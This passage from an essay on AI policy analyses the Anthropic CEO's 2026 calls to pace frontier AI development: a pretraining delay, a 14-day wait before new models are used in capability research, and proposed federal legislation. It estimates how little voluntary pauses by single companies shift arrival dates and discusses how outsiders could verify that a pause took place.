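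On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down whenever safeguards could not keep pace. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could substantially reduce the danger, provided developers used the time to improve safety. Business Standard reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all launched or announced products in the first days of October, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* (2026).

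Anthropic went further on 30 November with a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it will now start in January, or later if the company's safety work isn't ready. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

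Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He proposes federal legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside AI companies. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei would also block the training or release of models beyond certain levels of ability unless safety improved to match.

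In 2025, President Trump pushed in the opposite direction by pressing Congress to stop states from regulating AI, warning that a patchwork of state laws would let China catch up. Congress did not pass such a law that year. Amodei opposed that attempt and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Governments can therefore hasten or delay the arrival of transformative AI.

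China is the hardest issue for anyone who wants to slow AI down. Amodei would pair slower development with limits on chip exports, so that American companies could be careful without losing their lead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is already large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, because the answer would show whether Amodei objects to falling behind or to stopping at all.

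### How far the pauses move the date

Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be substantial for Anthropic's position in the market, but it has a much smaller effect on when transformative AI arrives. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks, compared with eightfold in a year.

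The waiting periods could add up to more because they apply to every new model. Suppose a company trains a leading model every 120 days and cannot make progress on the next one until it is allowed to use the latest. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 134 days and reduce the number of models the company produces a year by about 10%. A 60- to 90-day wait would reduce it by 33% to 43%. These are upper limits, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during its six-week delay.

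Competition limits the effect further. If a rival three months behind keeps going at full speed, a six-month pause by the leader delays the most advanced AI in the world by only three months. Voluntary pauses by single companies are therefore unlikely to provide the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would help. That would take a law or agreement covering every company near the front, which is a good reason for him to ask for legislation.

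Outsiders would also need a way to check that a pause had happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see training begin in January. In October, a month before the delay became news, Anthropic told investors about it. Since companies face legal penalties for false statements to investors, the author accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The post also points out that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt from the 14-day rule as safety work.

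Independent evaluators inside the companies could check such claims, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let them in. But thezvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that the proposed audits would do much to stop a company determined to evade them.

Even a well-enforced delay is useful only if people use the time. Ord's figures imply roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI within four years and 20% within five, so a one-year delay would lower the chance of arrival before 2031 from 20% to about 15%. In the illustrative table, this would raise the expected payoff of training specialists from 5.6 to 6.2, but a government that had not started training them would gain nothing from it.

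Because people can influence when transformative AI arrives, they may respond to a forecast in ways that make it wrong. Suppose forecasters warn that AI will transform the world in 2028, governments respond by slowing development, and the change comes in 2032. The forecasters would look mistaken even though their warning had delayed the change by four years. They can partly protect themselves by publishing two dates, one assuming that developers keep racing and one assuming that they slow down.
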